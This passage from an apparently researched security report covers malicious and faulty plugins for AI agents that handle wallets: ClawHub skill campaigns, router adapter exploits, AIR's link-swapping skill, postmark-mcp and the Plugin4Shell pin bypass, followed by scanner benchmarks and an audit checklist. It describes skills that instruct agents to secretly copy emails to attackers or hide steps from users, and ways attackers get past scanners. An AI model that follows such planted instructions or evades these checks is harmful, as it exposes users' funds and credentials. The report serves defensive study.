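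Of the 157 malicious skills, 118 ran harmful commands or outside code, 107 targeted credentials and 90 sent data out. One publisher made 85 of the 157 from a single template, each imitating a different brand. A smaller group manipulated the agent instead. One email skill included instructions to blind-copy an attacker and not mention it. A wallet skill might similarly add an unintended recipient to a payment. Another skill sent all the agent's requests meant for Claude through an attacker's server, which would give the attacker the same power as a hostile model router.

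The fake credentials were API and SSH keys. The checks looked for leaked credentials, unexpected connections, hidden code and attempts to gain extra privileges. A skill that put the wrong spender in a token approval might have passed all of these checks.

The confirmed rate was 0.16%, about 75 times lower than Koi's. Two other counts of OpenClaw skills, in *ClawdPwned* and *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), fall between those two rates.

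| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, ClawHub, about 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, ClawHub, 16 February | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| *ClawdPwned*, OpenClaw skills | 2,556 | 49 (likely) | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues, ClawHub, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, two other directories, January | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

Most of the gap comes from one campaign, ClawHavoc. Without its 335 skills, Koi's count would be six out of 2,857, or 0.2%. The attackers uploaded most of them within about a week, to a marketplace that was still small. Zhao and colleagues found a similar concentration in April, when two accounts, one of them hightower6eu, were responsible for 88% of the malicious skills.

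The standard of proof also differed. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if it misbehaved in the sandbox, so a skill that waited for a person to paste a command from another site could have been missed. When they reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't gone off within the 60 seconds. They therefore treat their count of 157 as a lower bound.

These percentages don't measure the risk to a particular user. Someone looking for a Solana wallet tool on ClawHub in early February probably faced a risk much higher than 12%, because the fakes were concentrated in that category.

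### Inflated rankings and surviving copies

According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the ClawHavoc attackers also gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings, so that the fakes ranked above the legitimate versions on ClawHub.

Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that the median skill had 515 downloads in June and that 78% of skills had neither a star nor a comment. A few hundred false downloads could therefore give a new skill more downloads than half the skills on ClawHub. The publisher of bob-p2p-beta also posed as an agent to advertise it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent that accepts such recommendations could install a skill that its operator has never seen.

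ClawHub distributes the files itself, so it can stop further downloads of a malicious skill. SkillsDirectory and skills.sh instead send users to GitHub, and *Context Matters* (2026) found 121 skills in those directories that pointed to repositories an attacker could take over. But removing a skill from ClawHub doesn't clean computers where it is already installed. Unit 42 describes fake updaters that scheduled tasks, which kept running after the user removed the skill.

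Copies can also remain in other directories. Tessl and Open Skill Index's *bob-p2p* page both carried the skill's instructions, including the link for buying $BOB. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a separate campaign against users of coding agents. By late November 2026, the attacker's original account was gone, but 487 public repositories still contained the malicious files.

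*Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) searched 137,470 skills for near-duplicates and found that those resembling malicious skills usually shared only the legitimate part. Only three of these matches were with a copy that also contained the malicious addition. A marketplace that deleted every near-duplicate of a malicious skill would mostly delete legitimate skills, so it has to check each copy for the harmful part.

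### ClawHub after the campaign

OpenClaw's creator responded in early February by letting users report skills, according to Secure Blink. ClawHub then added two automated checks, VirusTotal and its own ClawScan, and blocked downloads of skills flagged as malicious. On 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) warned that attackers could register skill names that AI assistants invent by mistake. ClawHub replied on 16 May that registering such a name wasn't enough for an attack, because its reviews and download blocks would stop a malicious release. The next day, someone published two fake TradingView assistants with the familiar false prerequisite. ClawHub's automated audit gave one of them a "Pass". Both were among five harmful skills that Unit 42 found still available that spring, and OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported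 them.

Another weakness was that outsiders could use official-looking names, which *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) covered in June. DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news summary, counts 23 impostors and reports no evidence of malicious code. It adds that ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June and had removed all 23 by 19 June.

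Of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed, only 23 were still identifiable on 15 July, and all 23 were labelled malicious or suspicious. ClawHub had 68,096 listings by then, and Xiong and Zhang found that far fewer new listings were appearing than in March. These July figures are the latest full counts in the studies, so they don't show how many malicious skills appeared during the autumn.

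Outsiders also have less information for checking skills. Xiong and Zhang report that the public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible between March and June, and that the site stopped showing users' comments. A user who wants to connect a wallet must therefore rely heavily on the automated labels or read the skill's files. Of the skills whose text Xiong and Zhang could analyze, 58% appeared to involve running shell commands, so such commands don't distinguish a malicious skill from an ordinary one.

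Removing malicious skills also leaves honest authors' mistakes in place. Among the ClawHub skills collected in March, Li and colleagues confirmed 315 with a flaw that could let input from the agent run as code. An attacker could exploit one of these through a malicious web page or email, without publishing anything on ClawHub.

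## Socket and LI.FI: misconfigured protocol adapters

In 2024, attackers stole about $15 million from users of Socket and LI.FI, two services that swap tokens and move them between blockchains. Each service had added a faulty protocol adapter to a contract that its users already trusted. No AI agent caused either loss, and neither company's report on its theft mentions one. But an agent that uses such a service runs the same risk, because the attackers could take the money even though the users had approved the right contract and the developers were honest.

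### One approval for every adapter

Someone with USDC on Ethereum who wants ether on Arbitrum needs an exchange and a bridge. Socket and LI.FI find a suitable combination and carry it out through one main contract, often called a router. The router uses a separate adapter for each exchange or bridge. Socket calls its adapters modules, and LI.FI calls them facets.

Users approve the router rather than each adapter, so the company can connect a new bridge without asking anyone for another approval. The drawback is that existing approvals also cover any adapter the company adds later.

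The router runs an adapter's code as if it were its own. If the adapter calls the USDC contract, the USDC contract sees the router as the caller and accepts any approval that a user has given the router. The theft therefore follows nearly the same path as an ordinary swap:

- Ordinary swap: user → router → adapter → exchange
- Theft: attacker → router → faulty adapter → USDC contract → another user's USDC goes to the attacker

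Whoever requests a swap supplies the address of the exchange and the calldata to send it. A safe adapter checks both against an allowlist. The faulty adapters didn't, which made the theft possible in four steps:

1. A user approves the router to spend USDC, perhaps months before the theft.
2. The attacker requests a swap but gives the USDC contract's address in place of an exchange's. The calldata asks for a transfer from the user to the attacker.
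3. The adapter forwards the call without checking it.
4. The USDC contract finds that the router has the user's approval, and it moves the tokens.

The attacker sends the transaction from a different wallet, so the victim signs nothing on the day of the theft. A confirmation screen like Base MCP's can't help at that point.

### Socket's mixed-up versions

Socket's loss came on 16 January 2024, through a new adapter called WrappedTokenSwapperImpl. In its post-mortem, Socket (2024) explains that developers first deploy an adapter (put its code on the blockchain), and an administrator then attaches it to the router. The team confused the version deployed before the code review with the reviewed version and attached the wrong one, so the company, rather than a plugin, in effect made an address error.

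The attached version let callers choose both the token contract and the calldata. The attacker requested a swap of zero tokens, so they needed no USDC of their own. They took about $3.3 million in two transactions, two minutes apart.

Socket learned of the theft from user complaints and the monitoring company Hexagate. It paused the adapter on every chain 14 minutes after the first transaction and 12 minutes after the second. That evening it sent the attacker a message on the blockchain. A week later it recovered 1,032 ETH, then worth $2.2 million. According to Socket's *Reimbursements for Affected Users* (2024), the company added $1.1 million to repay all 232 users in full.

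According to Rekt News' *Socket*, two security firms had audited Socket's contracts, but neither had examined the new adapter, which was three days old. One of those audits, Consensys Diligence's *Socket* (2023), took 30 person-days and covered the core contracts and three integrations, almost a year before Socket added the adapter.

Users of the wallet apps Rainbow and Zeal, which also used Socket, were safe despite the faulty code. The apps requested approval only for the amount of each transfer, according to Blockworks' *Socket Tech security breach affects multiple dapps and wallets*, so no approval was left for the attacker to exploit after the transfer.

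### LI.FI's missing check

LI.FI had a similar theft six months later, on 16 July 2024. It had added GasZipFacet, an adapter that turns tokens into the currency a user needs for network fees on another chain. LI.FI's *Security Incident Report 16th July* (2024) says that all its facets except GasZipFacet checked calls against a list of approved contracts and functions. The company blamed an individual's mistake in overseeing the deployment.

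The attacker took about $11.6 million in USDC and two other stablecoins from 153 wallets on Ethereum and Arbitrum. LI.FI disabled the facet on all chains and worked with law enforcement to trace the money. In its report, the company said it was considering how to compensate the victims in full.

LI.FI wrote that the theft happened within minutes of deployment, while Three Sigma's *Introduction to LI.FI* dates the facet's deployment to five days before the theft. Both could be right if LI.FI, like Socket, first put the code on the blockchain and attached it to the router later. In that case, an attacker had five days to find the missing check and wait for LI.FI to attach the code.

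An attacker had already used the same fault to steal about $600,000 in March 2022, when LI.FI's swap feature let callers make it call any contract, as Revoke.cash's *2022 LI.FI Hack* describes. By 2024 LI.FI had an allowlist to prevent this, but each facet had to apply it separately. Verichains' *LIFI Attack* traces the second theft to a function that passed the caller's data to LI.FI's shared swap code without the check. Putting the check inside the shared code would have been safer, because developers couldn't then forget it when adding a facet.

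LI.FI also told users that the theft affected only unlimited approvals. The blog Audit Your Contracts uses blockchain records to dispute this in *LI.FI Bridge Hack could have been $24.5M USD!* Of the 78 victims who lost USDC on Ethereum, only 37 had given unlimited approvals. One of the others had approved $400,000 and lost their entire balance of about $195,500.

This evidence is convincing because a token contract treats any unused allowance the same way. A limited approval protects the owner only if it is small or the intended transfer uses it up. Users who had approved a fixed amount and never spent it were at risk, and LI.FI's statement may have led some of them to leave their approvals in place.

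### SwapNet in January 2026

The same kind of fault caused a larger loss on 25 January 2026. SwapNet searches for good trading routes and was offered through several apps, including Matcha Meta. Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem* (2026) confirms that 18 of its users lost $13.43 million in total, nearly all of it from one user. An early estimate of $16.8 million included a separate theft from Aperture Finance, a service that manages users' positions on exchanges.

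Matcha Meta's default was a one-time approval through another contract. The victims had turned this off and approved SwapNet's contracts directly. Matcha Meta thinks an attacker was probably waiting for a large balance to become vulnerable. When one did on Base, the attack began 12 blocks later, or less than half a minute. SwapNet took 45 minutes to pause its contracts there, and the attacker reached 17 more users on three chains before the shutdown.

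Matcha Meta doesn't explain the fault. SwapNet hadn't published its code, so BlockSec's *$17M Closed-Source Smart Contract Exploit* (2026) reconstructed it from the compiled version on the blockchain. Callers could choose which exchange contract SwapNet would use, and the attacker named the USDC contract instead. This matches the 2024 thefts, although neither account suggests that SwapNet had just added an adapter.

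Aperture users lost about $3.67 million in a theft that its contract's checks failed to prevent. According to BlockSec's analysis, the contract apparently verified which spender it was approving but not which contract it would call next. It also compared the number of tokens returned by the swap with a figure the attacker supplied, so a swap that returned nothing could pass.

Matcha Meta responded by removing SwapNet and the option to turn off one-time approvals. It said the option had given users too much power at the expense of security. The same reasoning applies to agents, whose operators may never see which approval option a plugin uses.

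### An agent with the right router

Agents already use these services. ElizaOS's documentation lists LI.FI as the Ethereum plugin's first choice for swaps and transfers between chains. LI.FI has also released its own MCP server and skills, which it promotes in *Introducing LI.FI's API for Agentic Commerce*.

The router address in LI.FI's current guide for agents is the same one that attackers exploited in July 2024. LI.FI has since disabled the faulty facet, but the unchanged address shows the limits of an allowlist of addresses. An operator who had allowlisted the router in June 2024 would have had the correct address both before and during the theft, because LI.FI changed the code behind the address without changing the address itself.

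Transaction simulation would also have missed the problem. A simulation in June would have shown an ordinary approval and a successful swap, because the faulty facet wasn't attached yet. The theft took place in the attacker's transaction, which the agent's wallet could not simulate or refuse.

The size of the approval matters much more. LI.FI's *Token Approvals* describes three options and recommends that AI agents approve the exact amount. Suppose the agent from the vault deposit example, with 5,000 USDC in its wallet, swaps 100 USDC through a router that later gains a faulty adapter.

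| Approval | Allowance left after the swap | What an attacker could take later |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: 100 USDC | None | Nothing |
| Buffer: 200 USDC | 100 USDC | 100 USDC |
| Unlimited | Practically unlimited | 4,900 USDC, plus any that arrives later |

An exact approval still leaves tokens exposed if the swap fails and the approval stays in effect, as can happen in the vault deposit example. Matcha Meta included unused exact approvals among those at risk, so an agent should check the allowance after a failed swap and reset it to zero.

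Third-party plugins don't always follow LI.FI's advice. ClawHub's *LI.FI Skill*, an OpenClaw plugin, lets the agent leave out the approval amount, which makes the approval unlimited. It also requires the agent to skip LI.FI's simulation for every quote. Its author says the simulation doesn't work with the wallets the skill uses, which is plausible, but the agent still loses a useful check.

The skill's two automated reviews reached different results. ClawHub's *LI.FI Skill* (2026) shows that VirusTotal passed it in May with no findings and called its instructions security-conscious. ClawScan flagged the unlimited approval and the skipped simulation. VirusTotal was checking for malicious behavior, but a skill that isn't malicious can still have bad defaults that leave the whole wallet exposed to a later mistake by LI.FI.

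The agent's own transaction can also reach an unintended contract through a correct router if the router forwards arbitrary calls. Limits on function arguments can catch some of these cases. But neither these limits nor switching off the agent can stop an outsider from exploiting an approval the agent has already given.

### Wrong roles, chains and versions

Coinbase made a simpler mistake in August 2025, when one of its corporate wallets approved a contract that belonged to 0x, a reputable trading service, but was never meant to receive approvals. Anyone could make this contract perform arbitrary calls, and trading bots were watching for approvals. The Block's *Coinbase loses $300,000 to MEV bots following 0x swapper interaction* (2025) reports that the bots drained trading fees the wallet had collected. Rekt News' *Drained By Design* puts the loss at $550,000 and notes that 0x's documentation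 warned against such approvals.

Coinbase attributed the loss to a change in the wallet's setup, and nobody reported that an AI agent was involved. The contract worked as designed, so an audit of its code might have found no bug, and a list of genuine 0x contracts would have included it. An agent's allowlist therefore has to record what each address is for, so that the agent can call this contract during a swap but never approve it as a spender.

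Approvals to outdated contracts can cause losses long after a service stops using them. White's *Magic Eden users lose NFTs and $1.8 million in wETH* describes a 2026 theft through a payment processor that the NFT marketplace Magic Eden had stopped using in late 2024. Attackers took NFTs and about $1.78 million in a tokenized form of ether. A researcher moved another 23,155 NFTs to safety before attackers could take them. An agent that switches to a new router needs to cancel its approvals to the old one, because updating the plugin doesn't cancel them.

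Test addresses are easy to leave in a finished plugin because they can look similar to the real ones. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists contracts where agents can register an identity. The main network and test network addresses both begin with 0x8004A, so someone who compares only the first few characters will miss the difference.

On Ethereum and similar networks, a call sent to the wrong chain or a test address can succeed even if no contract exists at that address. The transaction runs no contract code, but any ether sent with it stays there. An agent that checks only whether the transaction succeeded could tell its user that a deposit had gone through.

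skills.sh's address list uses a reasonable test for this problem. Its authors asked the blockchain whether each address contained code and, for tokens, what symbol the contract reported. This catches empty addresses and some mix-ups. It can't expose a fake token that reports the symbol USDC, and it can't show that a working contract is the current version. Most of the list was last verified on 3 March 2026.

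LI.FI and Circle both tell developers never to hardcode addresses. LI.FI says to take the spender address from each new quote, because it can differ by route. This avoids outdated addresses, but the operator still needs a separate list to check each quote against. If the quoted address isn't on the list, the agent should stop until someone has checked it, even though this will sometimes delay a legitimate swap.

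No published incident report appears to describe an AI agent losing money through a faulty adapter or a wrong contract address. Such cases may still exist, because the blockchain doesn't record whether a person or an agent controlled a wallet. In one documented loss, the agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent the wrong amount. ChainCatcher reports that it sent 52,439,283 tokens when it meant to send about 52,439, possibly because it misread the token's decimals. A list of approved contracts wouldn't have caught this error.

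Coinbase's documentation describes one way an agent can end up on the wrong chain. One AgentKit template saves the agent's wallet in a file. If a developer changes the network but leaves the file in place, the program loads the old wallet instead of creating one on the new network. Coinbase presents this as a troubleshooting question and mentions no losses. But a developer who thought the agent had moved to a test network could keep spending real money, so it is worth checking which network the loaded wallet is on before the first transaction.

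## Auditing plugins before and after installation

An operator can check a plugin for wrong contract addresses before connecting it to a wallet. Marketplaces and security companies also screen plugins, mostly with automated scanners, but some plugins passed these checks and later sent agents to contracts their operators didn't expect.

### A test skill with one wrong link

In June 2026 the security company AIR published an experiment with a harmless skill called brand-landingpage, presented as a way to build web pages with Stitch, Google's design tool. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR submitted it to a skill marketplace on GitHub with about 36,000 stars. The marketplace accepted the skill after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. Every scanner AIR tried rated it safe, including Cisco's, NVIDIA's and the ones built into skills.sh.

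Those scanners read only the files in the skill. For setup, the files only directed the agent to follow documentation at a link on a domain that AIR owned. During the scans, the link led to Google's real documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal's script could have read any file the agent could.

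AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed that figure, and AIR was about to launch its own marketplace, but the method would work at any scale. A few weeks earlier, Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and three scanners on skills.sh, and concluded that an attacker can keep changing a skill until it passes.

For *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) read the skill's main file, which was still on GitHub in September, and found nothing wrong except the documentation's address. Its instructions to the agent were to trust that documentation, install what it required and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author might give the same instructions for a new tool.

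A wallet plugin with the wrong spender address would look much like a correct one to a reviewer, because everything else in it would be correct. The plugin might also link to a page of vault addresses, and whoever controlled that page could change an address after the review.

A link can become unsafe even if the plugin's author is honest. Manifold Security found that domains used as placeholders in AI agent skills were redirecting some visitors to scams (Ahmed, 2026, *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*).

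### Plugins that changed after gaining trust

AIR changed a page outside the skill. Other publishers changed the plugin itself once people were using it.

The MCP server postmark-mcp let agents send email through the Postmark service. An independent developer published it on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, where it reached about 1,500 downloads a week. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, Koi found in September 2025 that the first fifteen versions did only what the developer advertised. Version 1.0.16 added a command that copied every email to the developer's server.

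A careful audit of any of the first fifteen versions of the npm package postmark-mcp would have correctly found nothing wrong. A small change in a later version made it forward users' email. The developer deleted the package from npm after the security firm Koi contacted them, but installed copies kept forwarding email. Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were affected. An equally small change to a wallet plugin could replace the spender in every token approval.

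In August 2026, Zenity Labs reported a similar tactic on skills.sh, the directory that also offers a list of contract addresses for agents. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes how attackers cloned existing skills under slightly misspelled names, left them harmless until they had many downloads, and then added instructions to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, including repeated installs. Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages whose names the attackers had apparently reserved for later.

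Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified. As with postmark-mcp, users still had to delete their own copies.

### Plugin4Shell

Marketplaces try to prevent such changes by pinning, which ties a plugin to the version somebody reviewed. The pin is usually a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one snapshot of the code. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed on 17 September 2026 that pinning had failed in four popular coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it.

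Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that someone who controlled a plugin's repository could give different code a label identical to the pinned hash. Three of the agents would then install that code and report that they had installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI had a related fault with the same result. The fix is one extra check that compares the installed code with the pinned hash and stops if they differ.

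Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the fault in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could have replaced an installed plugin without the user doing anything.

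AIR has a commercial interest too, and it said in its announcement that customers of its own marketplace were safe. But two of the four companies changed their software in response, which is good evidence that the fault was real. AIR is also right that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the check has to happen on the user's machine.

The attack requires control of the plugin's repository, which the plugin's author has, as does anyone who takes the repository over. AIR had earlier reported such takeovers for 925 skills. An operator using a wallet plugin in one of these agents could have seen the reviewed hash displayed while the installed code specified a different spender.

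Red Hat (2026) describes Claude Code plugins that update without a fixed version or a hash, so reinstalling one fetches whatever is in the repository at that moment.

### How well scanners detect malicious skills

These cases show that scanners can miss an attack, but not how often they do. To measure this, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) built *MalSkillBench*, a benchmark of 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They found 703 of the malicious skills on ClawHub, took 27 from the test files of existing scanners and generated the other 3,214 with a language model. The harmless ones came from ClawHub's most downloaded skills.

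To confirm that a generated skill was malicious, the researchers ran it with a real coding agent in a sandbox and recorded its network connections, file access and commands. A language model also judged the results. Two researchers then checked a sample of 300 skills and agreed with every label.

The evidence is weaker for attacks made only of instructions, because these may leave no trace in the recorded activity. For these attacks, the language model judged the agent's written output instead. It counted a skill as malicious even if the agent recognized the attack and refused, so some of the skills it counted contain hostile text that doesn't work.

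| Scanner | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged | Code attacks detected | Instruction attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 96.5% | 83.1% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 99.2% | 74.8% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 46.9% | 18.7% |

Most scanners were worse at detecting attacks in instructions than in code. Sentry's scanner found 97.6% of the instruction attacks, so the paper's detailed results don't support the claim in its abstract that even the best scanner collapses on prompt injection.

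Sentry's main weakness is false alarms. Suppose 1% of the skills in a marketplace are malicious, close to the share that Zhao and colleagues found on ClawHub in April. Among 10,000 skills, Sentry's scanner would flag 98 of the 100 malicious ones and about 2,300 harmless ones. Only one alarm in 25 would be correct, so users would probably start ignoring the alarms.

VirusTotal, by contrast, flagged only four of the 4,000 harmless skills but found just 21.6% of the malicious ones. On the 703 skills from ClawHub, its detection rate rose to 87.9%, because most of those skills delivered known malware through a false prerequisite, as in ClawHavoc. But it found only three of the 33 ClawHub skills that mainly stole credentials. A "clean" result from VirusTotal is therefore decent evidence that a plugin doesn't contain familiar malware, but little evidence about where it sends money.

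The other scanners may not be much better at that. The benchmark has 15 categories of malicious behavior, including ransomware and credential theft, but none for a payment or approval to the wrong address. The nearest is probably content manipulation, in which a skill inserts false information into the agent's output. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of those attacks, and the language model version of Cisco's scanner caught 32.1%.

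False alarms also affect official plugins. In *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, Churchill (2026) ran NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for 71 suspicious patterns, on the skills his small company used. The scanner recommended against installing 15 of them, nearly all published by the makers of the agent software. The test covered one company and used only fixed rules, but blocking every skill that SkillSpector rejected would have removed tools the company relied on.

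### Scanners that connect the evidence

Newer detectors try to work out how a skill's parts work together. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a skill that offers to troubleshoot remote access. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a configuration file adds the user's Amazon cloud credentials to the bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file looks fairly ordinary by itself. The paper's detector, also called MALSKILLS, lists sensitive operations in all the files and traces how data moves between them.

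On 200 real skills, MALSKILLS wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills found with the share of flagged skills that are malicious, was 0.93 out of 1. The researchers then ran it on 150,108 skills from seven directories. It flagged 620, and a manual review confirmed 400 as malicious.

A 5% false alarm rate would have produced about 7,500 wrong alarms in the larger collection, so the harmless skills in the small test were probably unusually hard to classify. A scanner is much more practical when roughly two in three of its alarms are correct than when only one in 25 is. However, the larger scan can't show how many malicious skills MALSKILLS missed.

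*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) uses small language models that can run on the operator's own computer, which helps if a plugin contains private code. One model infers from a skill's description what it should need to do, and another judges whether the operations found in the skill's files fit that purpose. SkillLite's F1 score was 0.905 on MalSkillBench and 0.807 on a set of malicious skills that earlier researchers had confirmed in a sandbox.

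Comparing a skill with its stated purpose is a good way to expose a weather skill that reads SSH keys. It is less useful in the vault deposit example, because a lending plugin legitimately needs to approve a spender. The scanner would also need the vault's address to check that the spender is correct. A scan for malice would be even less likely to catch an honest author's typing error.

### An audit for wallet plugins

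The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to keep a list of approved plugins, record their versions and connections, and give them as little access as possible. This is sensible for any plugin. One that prepares or signs transactions also needs a check of its contract addresses and calldata, which an operator can do as follows:

1. List every address and where it comes from. Include contracts named in the text or code, as well as servers, linked pages and software packages that can supply an address later.
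2. Compare each contract with the protocol's own deployment list for that chain, checking all forty characters. Find the list independently, because a link inside the plugin could be false. Record what each contract is for, since a genuine contract may still be unsafe as a spender.
3. Read the instructions as well as the code, using a text editor that reveals invisible characters. Look for orders to follow an outside page, call another tool first, approve unlimited amounts, skip a simulation or hide something from the user.
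4. Request unsigned calls for several sample transactions and decode the calldata. Check the chain, target, function, spender, recipient and amount against each request.
5. Simulate the calls on a copied chain, then check the new allowances as well as the balances.
6. Pin the version and turn off automatic updates. After installation, compute a hash of the files on the disk and compare it with the hash of the files you reviewed.
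7. Review the plugin again at each update, starting with a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions.
8. Log every call that the plugin prepares, along with the request behind it.
9. Revoke approvals that the agent no longer needs.

A scanner is still worth running before the manual work, because it can reject familiar malware in a minute or less. SkillLite took about 27 seconds per skill on MalSkillBench. But a clean scan can't replace the address comparison.

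The work an audit takes depends on the plugin. A reviewer can compare each row of the table in Base's YO plugin with YO's own list, but has to learn Moonwell's addresses from the calls its server returns. A plugin for LI.FI takes more effort because the spender can differ by route, so the reviewer has to sample every route the agent will use.

For a single vault, the operator may find it easier to write a small plugin with fixed addresses than to audit someone else's. Hoppe recommends writing your own skills for security reasons. The operator would still need to check the addresses and test the calls, but no outside author could change them.

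### Finding the wrong spender

Decoding software displays the approval's calldata as a function name, an address and a number. In the vault deposit example, this reveals the wrong spender address whether it came from the plugin's text, its code or a remote server, as long as the plugin returns that address during the test.

The auditor expects the vault's address and 100,000,000 units. The faulty call contains a different address and the largest possible amount, which appears in the raw data as the letter "f" repeated 64 times. The amount should make the auditor suspicious, but the auditor can confirm that the call names the wrong contract only by checking the address against the deployment list.

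The auditor may find the wrong address sooner or later than this, depending on how it gets into the transaction.

| Source of the wrong spender | Step that finds it |
|---|---|
| The plugin's text or code | Comparing addresses with the deployment list |
| A linked page that already has the wrong address | Listing sources, then comparing addresses |
| A remote server that always returns it | Decoding sample calls |
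| A remote server that returns it only to certain wallets | Decoding, if the sample matches the target |
| A later version of the plugin | Comparing the update with the reviewed version |
| Text from another plugin in the same session | None, because this plugin is correct |

Simulating the deposit gives mixed results because an older allowance can let it succeed. An auditor should therefore test with and without an older allowance, and check the allowances recorded in the USDC contract after each test.

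On a copied chain, the auditor can also act as any address, since the money isn't real. The auditor could act as the unknown spender and try to take the remaining 4,900 USDC. If the transfer succeeds, it shows the operator the loss that the real approval would allow.

The test should include separate transactions as well as a batch, because a bad approval sent separately survives a failed deposit.

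If a remote server builds the calls, sample requests from an empty test wallet can miss an attack, because a dishonest server might target only wallets with large balances. Adding money to the test wallet on the copied chain wouldn't help, because the server would still check the real chain. The auditor can instead submit the address of the wallet that the agent will actually use. This is safe as long as the server returns unsigned calls and nobody signs them. It does show the server's owner which wallet might later use the service, but the agent's first real request would show that anyway.

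### Checks after installation

Version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp is a good reason to read the changes in every update. A comparison with version 1.0.15 would have shown the new command and the server that received the emails. In a wallet plugin, the same comparison would show a changed address. The operator shouldn't skip this check when an update is labeled as a minor fix, since the plugin's author chooses the label.

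Pinning a plugin doesn't prevent changes to the pages it links to or the remote servers it uses. To detect such changes, an operator can save the sample requests from the original audit, repeat them every week and compare the returned targets and spenders with the earlier results. Storing a hash of each linked page and checking it against the current version would also have exposed AIR's replacement, as long as AIR served the same page to the operator and the agents.

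Neither check would have caught the Socket and LI.FI faults, because the approved router stayed the same. The operator would have to monitor changes to the router or, more simply, leave no allowance that a faulty adapter could use.

A log should connect the user's request to the transaction by recording the plugin's version, the server's response, the decoded call and the transaction's identifier. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, because injected text could otherwise make the agent hide a bad transaction. An automatic alert for any spender outside the reviewed list would flag the faulty approval even if the user had seen the expected shares arrive.

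Such an alert may come too late, since a thief who controls the spender could act as quickly as the SwapNet attacker. The alert is more useful for finding an approval that nobody has exploited yet, such as a leftover allowance for a router.

Uninstalling the plugin doesn't cancel any approvals. Before revoking them, the owner should search the blockchain's approval records, because the plugin's log may omit approvals from other software. After swaps that use Permit2, the owner needs to check both the token's contract and Permit2 for approvals.

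If the plugin is malicious, the owner should stop the agent before revoking the approval, so that the agent can't grant it again. If the plugin could read the wallet's key, revoking the approval isn't enough and the owner needs a new wallet.

### What an audit can't find

A remote server can still change the spender after the audit. Sending more sample requests makes such a change in behavior harder to hide, but a dishonest service can easily delay its attack, as the model router that attacked only after 50 requests did. Ou and colleagues state explicitly that SkillLite is not meant to detect behavior that appears only at run time.

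An audit of one plugin also misses instructions that arrive from elsewhere, such as another server's tool description or a memory planted in the agent. An auditor could test all the plugins together, but the operator may add another later, and the agent will read new web pages and messages that nobody has reviewed.

The deployment list can be wrong too. If an attacker takes over the protocol's website, the list and the plugin may both contain the same false address. Comparing the list with an older saved copy or with the protocol's past transactions would help detect this, though a newly launched vault has little history to compare.

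Remote builders are the most serious of these gaps for a wallet. The operator can choose a plugin that builds its calls locally from reviewed addresses. If the protocol offers only a remote builder, something has to check the actual calldata every time before the wallet signs it.

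## Wallet permission models tested on one wrong call

A remote server can return a different spender the day after an audit. A wallet can still block the resulting call if it checks every call against rules that the agent can't change. But some common rules would allow the faulty approval from the vault deposit example.

### A policy as a function

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, define a permission policy as a function. It takes an agent, a transaction and the current state of the blockchain, and returns one of two answers:

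P(agent, transaction, state) = allow or deny

Some permission rules depend on the current state. A daily limit depends on how much the agent has already spent that day, and a temporary permission depends on the time. A plain list of allowed contracts allows the same contracts whatever the state is.

Xia and colleagues also require that a denied transaction change nothing on the blockchain, even if the agent combines several transactions that the policy would allow one at a time.

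The function evaluates only the agent's own transactions, not a thief's later use of a token approval, so the policy has to block the approval itself.

### The faulty approval under each policy

The wallet holds 5,000 USDC, and the faulty approval lets an unintended contract take an unlimited amount. This example assumes that the wallet runs the calls separately, so the approval takes effect by itself, and that the contract takes everything it can.

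| Policy | Example rule | Decision | Greatest loss from this approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted key | None | Allow | 5,000 USDC, plus any that arrives later |
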